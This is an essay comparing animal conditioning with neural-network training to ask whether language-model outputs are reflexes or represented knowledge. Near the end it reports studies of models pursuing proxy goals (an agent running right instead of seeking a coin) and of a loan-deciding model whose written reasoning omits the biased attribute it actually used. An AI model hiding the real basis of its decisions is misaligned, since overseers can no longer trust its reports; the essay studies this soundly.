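*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes another version, in which the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty at first and ignored any food or water they came across. When they later returned to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. Even if the rats had only linked each place with the next, as an associationist can say, these links would join places to places, not a stimulus to a movement, and a rat could use them to reach whatever it needed.

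Critics of the parity argument can also use latent learning. If rats acquire knowledge without reward, perhaps human knowledge comes only from what conditioning has not shaped. Gradient descent set all of a network's weights, so on this view the network would have no source of knowledge. To answer the critics, we need an example of behaviour that reward has shaped but that still draws on knowledge.

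### Making a reward worthless

A rat that presses a lever for food could be acting from reflex or from knowledge. If the food has only strengthened a bond between the sight of the lever and the movement, the rat should keep pressing even when it no longer wants food, because the bond contains nothing about food. If the rat knows what the lever delivers, it should press less.

Adams and Dickinson turned this into a test in 1981. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure, called outcome devaluation. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the pellets worthless to the rats, either by letting them eat their fill or by giving them a drug that makes them feel sick after eating the pellets. Finally, they return the rats to the lever but deliver no pellets, because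 a rat that tasted a pellet it now disliked could learn from that to stop pressing.

After moderate training, the rats press less for the worthless food than for food they still want, and psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. After extensive training, the rats keep pressing for the worthless food, which psychologists call a *habit*.

This answers the critics because the moderately trained rats' pressing depended both on past food rewards and on information about what pressing would bring. Before the food lost its value, an observer could not have told a goal-directed press from a habitual one by watching the movement.

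Repetition doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. De Wit and colleagues cite work in which rats that could choose between two responses during training remained goal-directed after extensive practice. Whether a habit forms therefore depends on the task as well as the number of repetitions.

### The difficulty of creating habits in people

A 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show the overtraining effect in people, but de Wit and colleagues failed to find it in five experiments. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised each response twice, and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist in full view of the students and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that side.

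Two of the other experiments closely followed Tricomi's. People pressed keys for two different snacks, then ate so much of one that they no longer wanted it. In the first experiment, one group practised for a day, making about 1,900 presses on average, and another practised for three days, making about 8,600. Both groups then pressed less for the unwanted snack, and the extra practice made no detectable difference. A statistical comparison favoured no effect of extra practice by a factor of about four, which is moderate support.

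The practice may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study suggesting that a new everyday habit takes 66 days to form on average. Tricomi's participants also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have weakened their control over what they did. Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a mobile game and found more habitual behaviour after longer training, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude 30 to 50 percent of participants.

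These disputes concern how repetition creates habits, whereas premise 2 requires only that experiments can distinguish the two kinds of behaviour. Better evidence for that comes from studies in which people press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. A picture that earlier signalled popcorn makes them favour the popcorn key, even after they have lost their appetite for popcorn. Without the picture, they adjust their choices to what they want. So pressing the same key can be either a response to a picture or an attempt to get a snack.

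De Wit and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there. Their habit made no such difference in a meeting room.

In the devaluation test, someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or just poor control over a weak one, so continuing is less clear evidence of habit than stopping is of knowledge.

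Researchers could give language models a similar test. Suppose developers train a shopping assistant with reward to enter a discount code at every checkout. A user then tells it that the code now adds a fee. If the assistant stops entering the code without further training, it has used information about what the code does. If it keeps entering the code even though it can correctly state the new price, the checkout page probably triggers the behavior directly.

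### What Pavlov's procedure teaches

Rescorla argued in his 1988 paper that animals learn relations among events even in Pavlovian conditioning. This kind of learning seems the most likely to produce mere reflexes, because the animal doesn't have to do anything to get the food or shock.

His case rests partly on an experiment in which rats received shocks during 40 percent of the periods when a tone sounded. Rats that received no other shocks learned to fear the tone. Other rats were shocked just as often during the tone, but shocks were equally likely without it, so the tone did not help predict them. These rats showed little or no fear of the tone.

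A second piece of evidence is that the conditioned response can differ from the original one. A shock makes a rat jump, but a tone that signals a shock usually makes it freeze. If conditioning only attached an old response to a new stimulus, the rat would jump at the tone.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain the results with the tone using simple links, so they do not settle the matter alone. Shocks without the tone make the box itself a predictor, and the box then blocks learning about the tone. Devaluation gives better evidence that the animal has stored something about the outcome. If a rat learns that a sound signals food and the food later makes it ill, it will respond less to the sound, even if it never heard the sound while ill.

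Some conditioned responses do persist despite what the person knows, like the nausea the diner feels at the smell of lutefisk. So knowing that a response came from Pavlovian conditioning doesn't tell us whether it will persist in this way, and we need to test the particular response.

### The two-step task

Psychologists also separate the two kinds of control with the *two-step task*. Suppose a red bus goes to the harbour market three times out of four and otherwise to the hill market, while a blue bus does the reverse. One market gives a free sample to 90 percent of visitors and the other to 10 percent, but you don't know which is which.

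Suppose you take the blue bus, it unusually goes to the harbour, and you get a sample. A *model-free* learner repeats whatever action came before a reward, so it takes the blue bus again. A *model-based* learner uses its knowledge of the routes and takes the red bus, which is more likely to go back to the harbour. If the harbour is indeed generous, the chance of a sample is

$$\text{red: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

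$$\text{blue: } 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

The two learners differ only after an unusual journey:

| Last journey | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual market, sample | Same bus | Same bus |
| Usual market, no sample | Other bus | Other bus |
| Unusual market, sample | Same bus | Other bus |
| Unusual market, no sample | Other bus | Same bus |

According to *CogBench* (2024), people combine model-based and model-free strategies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites evidence that they rely more on the model-free strategy when another task overloads their working memory.

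The evidence for equating model-free learning with habit is weak. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who made more model-based choices adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but how model-free their choices were did not predict how well they adjusted. The researchers behind the mobile game even found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) treats it as an open question whether these strategies drive animal behaviour at all.

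### One learning method inside another

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task with the same probabilities as the buses and markets. A recurrent network carries activations over from one moment to the next. They trained its weights with a model-free rule that makes rewarded actions more likely. The better destination changed from one short series of trials to the next, while the routes stayed the same. At each step, the network also received its own last action and the reward that followed.

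The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new series. It still learned from one trial to the next, which it could do only through its activations, and its choices showed the model-based pattern. Without information about rewards, it performed at chance. The training rule had produced a second learning method inside the network, an effect called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

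The same paper describes a similar result from an experiment inspired by Harry Harlow's 1949 work with monkeys. Harlow had monkeys choose repeatedly between two objects, one of which always hid food, and then replaced them with a new pair. After enough practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with each new pair to know which object to choose. The trained network did the same with pictures it had never seen, so it had learned something more general from reward than which picture to choose.

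Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that this happens in the brain. In their theory, dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, to learn by a faster method of its own. They simulated a task in which people learn faster when the chances of reward keep changing than when they are stable. With its weights frozen, their network also adjusted how fast it learned, and 37 percent of its units tracked how changeable the task was. The network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the rule that had trained it.

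This is another counterexample to the idea that we can read off how a trained system works from the rule that trained it. But the two-step result doesn't show that the network planned ahead. It could instead have tracked which market was generous and learned which bus to take in each case. Suppose it starts out with no idea which market is generous. After a sample at the harbour, the probability that the harbour is the generous one is

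$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

A visit to the hill market without a sample gives the same result. In both cases the network should take the red bus next, whichever bus it took before. This rule reproduces the model-based column of the table without the network predicting where a bus will go.

The conference abstract *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Ji-An and Mattar, 2022) reports evidence for this explanation. Ji-An and Mattar trained recurrent networks on the task and compared the networks' choices with those of several methods. Trial by trial, the choices matched a method that tracks the hidden situation, not the model-based one, and further training brought the networks' activations closer to the tracking method. The same doubt applies to *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), which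 classified GPT-3's choices in this task as model-based.

Either explanation rules out a simple bond between the last reward and the last action. A state that tracks which market yields more reward can be wrong, for example after a run of bad luck. But it guides only one kind of choice, so it does not qualify as represented knowledge.

### Whether networks show latent learning

Lampinen and colleagues gave networks tests closer to Tolman's. In one, they trained small transformers on 4,096 artificial codes, each pairing 40 symbols with other symbols. Some training texts listed all the pairs in a code, and others used the code to translate a string of symbols. For some codes, they left certain pairs out of the translations but kept them in the lists.

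After training, the network could recite the complete list for a code. If the prompt included the list, the network could also translate with pairs it had never used in a translation. Without the list in the prompt, it almost always failed to translate with those pairs, even though it had stored them in a form it could recite.

In another test, a network moved through mazes that each contained 20 objects. Training sent it to 15 of them, and it often passed the other five on the way. When the researchers then sent it to one of those five, it did much worse than with the 15 it had practised finding. Its training had also required it to reconstruct what it saw, so it had not simply ignored the objects.

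The networks did much better when the researchers put a relevant text or episode from training back into their context, where they could use it like any other information in a prompt. This nearly solved the problem with the codes and improved performance in the mazes, though not to anywhere near the level for practised objects. The researchers chose the relevant material themselves, so these results don't show that a network could find the right memory on its own. The networks also needed training examples that let them practise using information from earlier in the same text. Without such examples, accuracy was about 6 percent on the codes and 12 percent on reversed facts, even with the relevant text supplied.

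These failures, such as the reversal curse, are evidence that training often ties information to the task in which the network learned it. But they don't support the uniform-training argument. A network uses the same information narrowly when that information is in its weights and flexibly when it is in the prompt, so the test detects a difference that wouldn't exist if the argument were right.

The results also come from small networks that the researchers trained from scratch. Lampinen and colleagues stress that networks often generalise from what they store in their weights. In their own experiments, when similar things tended to share properties, a network could correctly infer an unstated fact, such as that eagles have wings, from their associations with other birds. It did worse when the researchers reduced these clues.

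Brains may succeed at latent learning because they also store memories of particular episodes. Damage to the hippocampus, which stores these memories, impairs latent learning in some experiments with rats, but not in all. A rat that remembers an earlier walk through the maze can use that memory for a new purpose, much as the network could use an old text when it was back in the prompt.

### Skinner and Dennett on the law of effect

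Someone can escape the parity argument by giving up the distinction for people too. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who did most to develop the study of operant conditioning, came close to doing so. Rothschild notes that he extended operant conditioning to all human behaviour, including language and culture. He also objected to explaining what people do by knowledge in their heads. On his view, saying that a woman knows her way home only describes her behaviour, and her past reinforcement explains it. Her answer "Paris" would then be a conditioned response, as much as a chatbot's is.

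This position is consistent, but it makes the uniform-training argument much less interesting as a claim about AI. Anyone who uses the argument to contrast a chatbot's trained reactions with a person's knowledge can't appeal to Skinner, because he would deny that the person has that kind of knowledge either.

Skinner's position also has trouble doing without the distinction. Suppose two rats press a lever at the same rate for the same pellets. Both become ill after eating the pellets, but only the one with less training stops pressing. Skinner could explain this by their different histories, but the rats now have different mechanisms for pressing the lever, and we need some way to describe that difference. Skinner himself separated behaviour that consequences have shaped directly, such as driving by feel, from behaviour that follows a rule, such as driving by an instructor's directions. He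 explained both by reinforcement, but they differ in what controls the driver at the time.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted the law of effect but not Skinner's conclusion. In "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" (1975), he argued that an explanation of intelligence must not presuppose intelligence. Selection meets this requirement because it can preserve what works without any understanding of why it works. But Dennett saw no reason for selection to operate only on actions an animal has performed. A brain could produce several possible actions, test them internally, and carry out only the one that passes.

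For example, a man writes an angry email to his boss, imagines her reading it, and deletes it. He has never sent such an email, so no punishment has weakened this response. Imagining her reaction takes the place of a real punishment, but it is a good substitute only if the boss he imagines resembles the real one. On Dennett's account, selection produced the ability to run such tests, through evolution and earlier learning, but the man still uses information about his boss.

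Dennett's proposal therefore allows selection to produce a mind without making each of its outputs a reflex. It doesn't identify which systems test possible actions internally. A chatbot that writes two travel plans might reject one because a museum is closed on Mondays, or only because it has learned that good answers usually mention a rejected plan. To find out which, we could change the museum's closing day in the prompt and see whether the chatbot rejects a different plan.

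### Which differences between people and networks matter

Rothschild notes that people have inborn structure that may help them learn about numbers, space and other agents, and that success in AI doesn't disprove this. Such structure could explain why children learn from far less data than language models do. But it can't be what distinguishes knowledge from reflex, because many inborn responses, such as salivating at food, are reflexes. Evolution is also a process of selection, so if everything produced by selection were reflex, inborn structure would be too.

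Perception matters more, but to the question of what a model's states are about rather than whether the distinction between reflex and knowledge applies. A person can see that a bridge has closed, while a text-only language model depends on what people have written about it. Bender and Koller's octopus example concerns the same question.

Continual learning is relevant to which outputs count as knowledge. A person who hears that a bridge has closed can remember it next week and use it for many purposes. A language model with fixed weights loses the news when the conversation ends, unless something stores it and adds it to a later prompt. This limits the model's knowledge, but the distinction between reflex and knowledge still applies to each of its answers.

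A more serious problem for the comparison is that habits and goal-directed actions depend partly on separate brain circuits. De Wit and colleagues cite evidence for this from brain damage in rats and brain scans in people. If every output of a network used the same mechanism, we could learn little about it from the animal experiments. But the earlier experiments on removing memorised text from a language model suggest that recitation and logical reasoning depend on partly different weights. The two kinds of behaviour also don't need separate locations, because the distinction depends on how the system uses its information.

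Richard Sutton, who with Barto connected conditioning to machine learning, has questioned the comparison between animals and networks. In a 2025 podcast interview that Rothschild quotes, he said, "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." In supervised learning, the training data supply the right answers, as they do in next-token prediction. Sutton pointed out that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school. Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labelled examples, but he suggests that brains may create something similar by predicting what they will sense next and comparing the prediction with what happens.

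If Sutton is right, premise 1 of the parity argument can't be that people and language models learn in the same way. It can still be that reward and prediction error shape people, which is enough to show that a history of training is compatible with knowledge. Sutton's view weakens the uniform-training argument more, because that argument depends on gradient descent being similar to animal conditioning. If animals don't learn the way a language model does in its first phase of training, we have even less reason to call "Paris" a conditioned response.

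## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

With enough practice, a rat's goal-directed lever-pressing turns into a habit, and nobody can identify the press at which it changes. Reflex and knowledge may therefore be two ends of a scale. A defender of the uniform-training argument could then make a weaker claim, that some network outputs are closer to knowledge than others but there is no fact about which ones are reflexes. Whether this claim matters depends on what changes along the scale and what people want to use the distinction for.

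Philosophers have mostly asked this question about single steps in thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that association and inference differ in kind, while Cameron Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as having a hierarchy of mechanisms, several of which may contribute to one answer.

### Why a stronger link never becomes a thought

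The best argument for a difference in kind is that an association between concepts lacks the structure to specify how they are related. Suppose someone links the concepts *Audrey*, *wronged* and *Max*, so that each brings the others to mind. However strong the link is, it doesn't determine whether Audrey wronged Max or Max wronged Audrey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a version of the *problem of predication*, which also arises for the link between *green* and *toucan*.

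Inference depends on this kind of structure. The rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe in *Non-Inferential Transitions* apply to thoughts of a certain form on any subject, while a link between rain and cancelled games helps only with thoughts about rain and games.

If the difference is real, it should show up in experiments. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, predicted that if implicit attitudes are associations, rational argument should not change them. He argued that it does. For example, suppose you learn that a man you dislike can't stand your new neighbour. Two negative associations should make her less appealing, but reasoning may lead you to think better of her.

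On this view, the difference in kind applies to single steps rather than whole answers. One answer can therefore depend more on inference than another, even if every step is wholly inference or wholly association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that inference may account for only a small part of mental life.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard for inference is also stricter than the standard for represented knowledge. A rat's map of a maze probably has no sentence-like structure, but the rat still knows where the food is. If networks had no sentence-like states, they would make no inferences by that standard, but their outputs could still draw on represented knowledge.

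Some mechanisms in networks follow rules that ignore content. Beckmann and Queloz describe the *induction head*, which completes repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and "Michael" comes up again, one part of the network has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and another part uses that mark to make "Jordan" more likely. The same mechanism works for random strings, so it is more than a link between two names. But it only copies earlier text and does not draw conclusions.

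Millière and Buckner describe a case closer to inference, in which researchers trained a transformer to give the value of the last variable in short programs with chains of assignments, such as $a = 7$, $b = a$, $c = b$. The transformer first relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents, but ended up with a general method for following the chain, whatever the letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner leave open whether this is a bare inferential transition. Still, small training steps led to a different way of working, so gradual training doesn't show that the resulting difference is only one of degree.

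### Inference as refined association

Buckner starts from animals and infants, which seem to make inferences without language. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, he thinks that theories based on rules or on "taking" can't account for these inferences. He therefore sets a lower bound for inference. A creature makes an inference if it judges what type of situation it is in by the situation's similarity to earlier cases, and acts on that judgement.

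The lions that attack giraffes stuck in sand meet this standard because the sight of a giraffe is an ambiguous cue. If the lions simply linked that sight to attacking, they would attack giraffes on firm ground too.

Words can be ambiguous cues too. Suppose a user asks how much capital a bank in France must hold. A network that relied only on an association between "capital" and "France" would answer "Paris". A network that uses the rest of the sentence to determine what "capital" means is further along Buckner's scale, and one that can also explain why regulators set the amount is further still. At each stage, more of the situation influences the answer, and superficial resemblance to earlier questions matters less.

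Buckner's view makes the distinction one of degree, but the scale still has a lower end. Millière and Buckner hold that a language model reasons, even in Buckner's minimal sense, only if it uses general procedures that respond to structure, and that merely activating memorised pairs does not count. So someone who accepts Buckner's view can still call a recited password a reflex.

People's mistakes in logic seem to support Buckner. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call a *content effect*. Millière and Buckner report that language models show similar effects and tend to be less confident on the problems that take people longer. We would expect the subject of an argument to affect inference like this if inference were refined association, but two separate mechanisms that interfere with each other would produce the same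 pattern.

Evidence from inside models favours interference for at least one kind of problem. Beckmann and Queloz cite researchers who found a circuit that correctly processes the form of an argument, though mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it. A model readily accepts that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions, given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, although this argument is also valid. This difference of degree in the model's responses appears to come from mechanisms that differ in kind.

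### Several mechanisms behind one answer

Beckmann and Queloz rank three levels of understanding above word-for-word memorisation and shortcuts based on shallow statistics. *Conceptual understanding* requires an internal feature that connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* adds factual connections between features, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and may include tracking changes. *Principled understanding* requires a single procedure that replaces a collection of memorised cases, as in the network that learned modular addition.

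The hierarchy mainly ranks mechanisms by how well they unify their subject, not by how many behaviours they can guide. The circuit for modular addition is at the top, above the fact that Paris is the capital of France, even though the circuit serves only one task and the fact can help with many. We therefore can't simply pick a level and call everything above it represented knowledge.

Mechanisms from several levels can operate at once. When Claude 3.5 had to name Michael Jordan's sport, words such as "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of sports in general, including football. The name "Michael Jordan" strongly raised the score of basketball and lowered those of rival sports. Both effects together produced the answer "basketball", so the useful question is how much each mechanism contributed.

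An invented example makes the question precise. Suppose that a model asked about today's weather outputs either "I can't access the internet" or a forecast. Let $d$ be the score of the sentence minus the score of the forecast. The probability of the sentence is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

A familiar wording, such as "What's the weather today?", adds 3 to $d$ through a link that fine-tuning strengthened. An internal state that represents whether the model has a search tool adds 2 when it doesn't and subtracts 2 when it does.

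| Question | Search tool | $d$ | Probability of "I can't access the internet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | No | 5 | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar wording | No | 2 | 0.88 |
| Familiar wording | Yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| Unfamiliar wording | Yes | −2 | 0.12 |

This model represents whether it has a search tool, and that information affects its answer every time. Yet when the question is worded in a familiar way, the model usually outputs a denial even when it has the tool. Someone who tried only that wording might well conclude that the denial was a pure reflex.

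### When a graded difference is enough

People who rely on a language model can often use the distinction between reflex and knowledge without a sharp boundary between the two. They can judge whether the model's ability is close enough to knowledge for their purpose, much as a ship's captain compares the depth of the water with how far her ship extends below the surface.

One use is deciding how much to trust a statement. With familiar wording, the model in the example is 0.99/0.73, or about 1.4, times as likely to deny having internet access when the denial is true as when it is false. With unfamiliar wording, the ratio is 0.88/0.12, or about 7. A pure reflex would have a ratio of 1, so its output would be no evidence about the tool. The ratio may be all a user needs to decide whether to believe the sentence, but it doesn't measure everything that matters for represented knowledge, since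 a state could track the tool perfectly and still affect only this one sentence.

Another use is correcting mistakes. Adding a fact to the prompt may be enough to change an answer controlled by stored information, but developers probably have to retrain the model if the wording controls the answer. In the example, when the wording is familiar, connecting the tool lowers the probability of the sentence only to 0.73, so the developers would also have to weaken the link to the wording.

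Treating the difference as one of degree is less satisfactory when someone needs assurance about every case. A rule that applies to any argument of a certain form also covers subjects nobody has tested, while judgements of similarity become less reliable as cases get less familiar. So it matters whether a model uses a rule, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that finding one isn't enough, because shortcuts that take less computation may overwhelm it. They say people have a distinctive ability to override such shortcuts and look for simpler explanations, while the mechanisms in a language model seem to lack any central control.

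### Stock sentences and refusals

Fine-tuning teaches models to say things like "I have no feelings" and "I can't help with that", often by training them on almost exactly those words. The comparison with conditioning is most convincing for these outputs, but even here a model can behave correctly in training for more than one reason. In a post on models that pursue reward, OpenAI cites an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Another system seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital that took them.

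Two models, A and B, might both answer "I can't access the internet" when a user asks for today's weather and no search tool is available. In A, the word "today" triggers the answer, while in B the answer depends on a state that represents whether a search tool is available.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks whether to take an umbrella right now | Invents a forecast | Says it can't check |
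| The user asks for a synonym of "today" | Says it can't access the internet | Suggests a synonym |
| The user wants help planning a week outdoors | Promises to look up the forecast every morning | Suggests that the user look it up |
| A developer connects a search tool and describes it in the prompt | Still says it can't access the internet | Uses the tool |

The same sentence is a reflex in A and expresses knowledge in B, even though developers may have fine-tuned both on the same examples. B's answer stays the same when the question is rephrased, fits its other answers, and changes when the relevant fact changes. A's answer depends on a surface cue and doesn't affect anything else A does. A third model might pass the first two tests and fail the others, and reporting those results would be more informative than forcing the model into one category.

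Fixed wording is weaker evidence than any of these tests. A receptionist may say "We're closed on Mondays" in the same tone forty times a week and still know that it is true. If the opening hours change, she will stop saying it. Conversely, a model could have learned twenty ways to phrase the same denial and produce all of them in response to the same cue.

"I can't help with that" may be a stock phrase, but the network first has to treat a request as one to refuse. Researchers at Anthropic have found circuits in large models for refusing unsafe requests, which Beckmann and Queloz mention. Such a circuit might detect either dangerous words or dangerous requests, so finding one doesn't settle whether the refusal is a reflex. If a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program, the word has probably triggered the refusal.

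Suppose a user asks for a dog biscuit recipe with chocolate in it, and the model declines because chocolate is poisonous to dogs. The model helps when the recipe calls for carob, which dogs can eat, and it warns another user who mentions leaving a box of chocolates within a puppy's reach. The state behind the refusal then represents something about chocolate and dogs, and it also affects answers that aren't refusals. Even when a refusal uses the words "I can't", the knowledge it expresses is usually about the request rather than the model.

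A mistaken refusal may also come from a representation. If the model wrongly classified carob as poisonous, it would refuse the harmless recipe, and it should also warn people about carob elsewhere. If it didn't, the refusal more likely came from a link to the phrase "for my dog."

### Models that describe their own tendencies

A model's self-descriptions would be more informative if developers hadn't trained it to give them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in certain ways without training them to describe the behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that models that had learned to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked how they decide between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example from the study, in which a model trained on insecure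 code stated, "The code I write is insecure".

This training had not rewarded the descriptions, so they are not stock sentences like "I have no feelings". *Emergent Introspective Awareness* concludes that the models must have used privileged access to their own internals, meaning information that an outside observer of their behaviour would lack. That may be too strong, because training might have made ideas of risk more active in general, which would favour both risky bets and the word "risk-seeking". The model would then not need to represent its own tendencies.

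Work on the mechanism makes this simpler explanation harder to dismiss. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced the effect with a very small change to a model's weights. Their method leaves an original table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds a correction built from just two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{T}$$

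For an input $x$, the output of this part of the network becomes

$$W'x = Wx + (a^{T}x)\,b$$

The correction can only push the output along the direction $b$, and the input determines how far. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the behavioural effect by adding a single fixed vector to the activations. They also found that the self-awareness was specific to each domain, with independent representations for different tasks.

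One small change can affect both what a model does and how it describes itself. Represented knowledge requires a common cause of this kind, but we would expect the same result if the change made one idea more active everywhere. Asking the model to describe other people's attitude to risk helps separate these explanations. If it called everyone risk-seeking, we would have little reason to think its description of itself was about the model in particular.

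A result by Plunkett and colleagues, also reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, is hard to explain by a single active idea. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. In choosing a flat, for example, quiet might count heavily in favour, distance from a station slightly against, and a balcony hardly at all. The models could report their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports. A general push towards one idea would not produce several different numbers, each matched to the right attribute.

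Other evidence comes from models' predictions about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did better than other models trained on the same data about that behaviour. When the researchers then changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, whereas a memorised self-description would have stayed the same. The receptionist likewise gives a different answer when the opening hours change.

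Models may also have useful information about what they know. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work from 2022 in which larger models were well calibrated when they judged their own answers. When a well-calibrated model rates answers as 80 percent likely to be correct, about 80 percent of them are. If such a model says "I'm not sure", the statement is evidence about that particular answer, even if developers taught it the phrase.

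*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) extends the evidence to models' explanations of their answers by measuring whether reading an explanation makes it easier to predict what the model will do in related cases. The explanations helped for all the models tested, and the study found an advantage from privileged access. However, an explanation can improve predictions and still leave out an important cue.

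*Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, describes such an omission. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to decide on loan applications according to simple biases, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The models learned to decide entirely by the relevant attribute but rarely mentioned it in their written reasoning. The researchers warn that the work is incomplete and not up to publication standard.

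This conflicts less with Betley and colleagues' results than it seems to. They asked models about their general tendencies, whereas the loan study checked whether a model's reasoning about particular decisions mentioned the real reason. The loan models were rewarded for the right decision and had no incentive to name the attribute. A small model may also be worse at describing itself, and "insecure code" may be a more familiar idea to a model than a preference for Canadians. To find out which difference matters, researchers could ask the loan models directly whether they favour any nationality, and compare models of several sizes after the same training.

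The loan model might also become more reflex-like with more training. In a comment on *Do models say what they learn?*, a reader predicts that a model trained for long enough would respond only to the keyword in the application. Written reasoning sometimes goes wrong, so a direct link from "Canadian" to approval would earn the reward more reliably. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would resemble the way a rat's lever-pressing becomes a habit after long training.

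The results on tendencies do not carry over easily to the statement "I have no feelings". Researchers can make a model riskier and see whether its self-description changes, just as a developer can connect a search tool, but nobody knows how to give a model feelings or take them away to see whether the statement changes. Rephrased questions and checks on related answers can still show that the denial draws on stored information about language models, as Kaiser and Enderby's results suggest, but not that it would change if the model had feelings.
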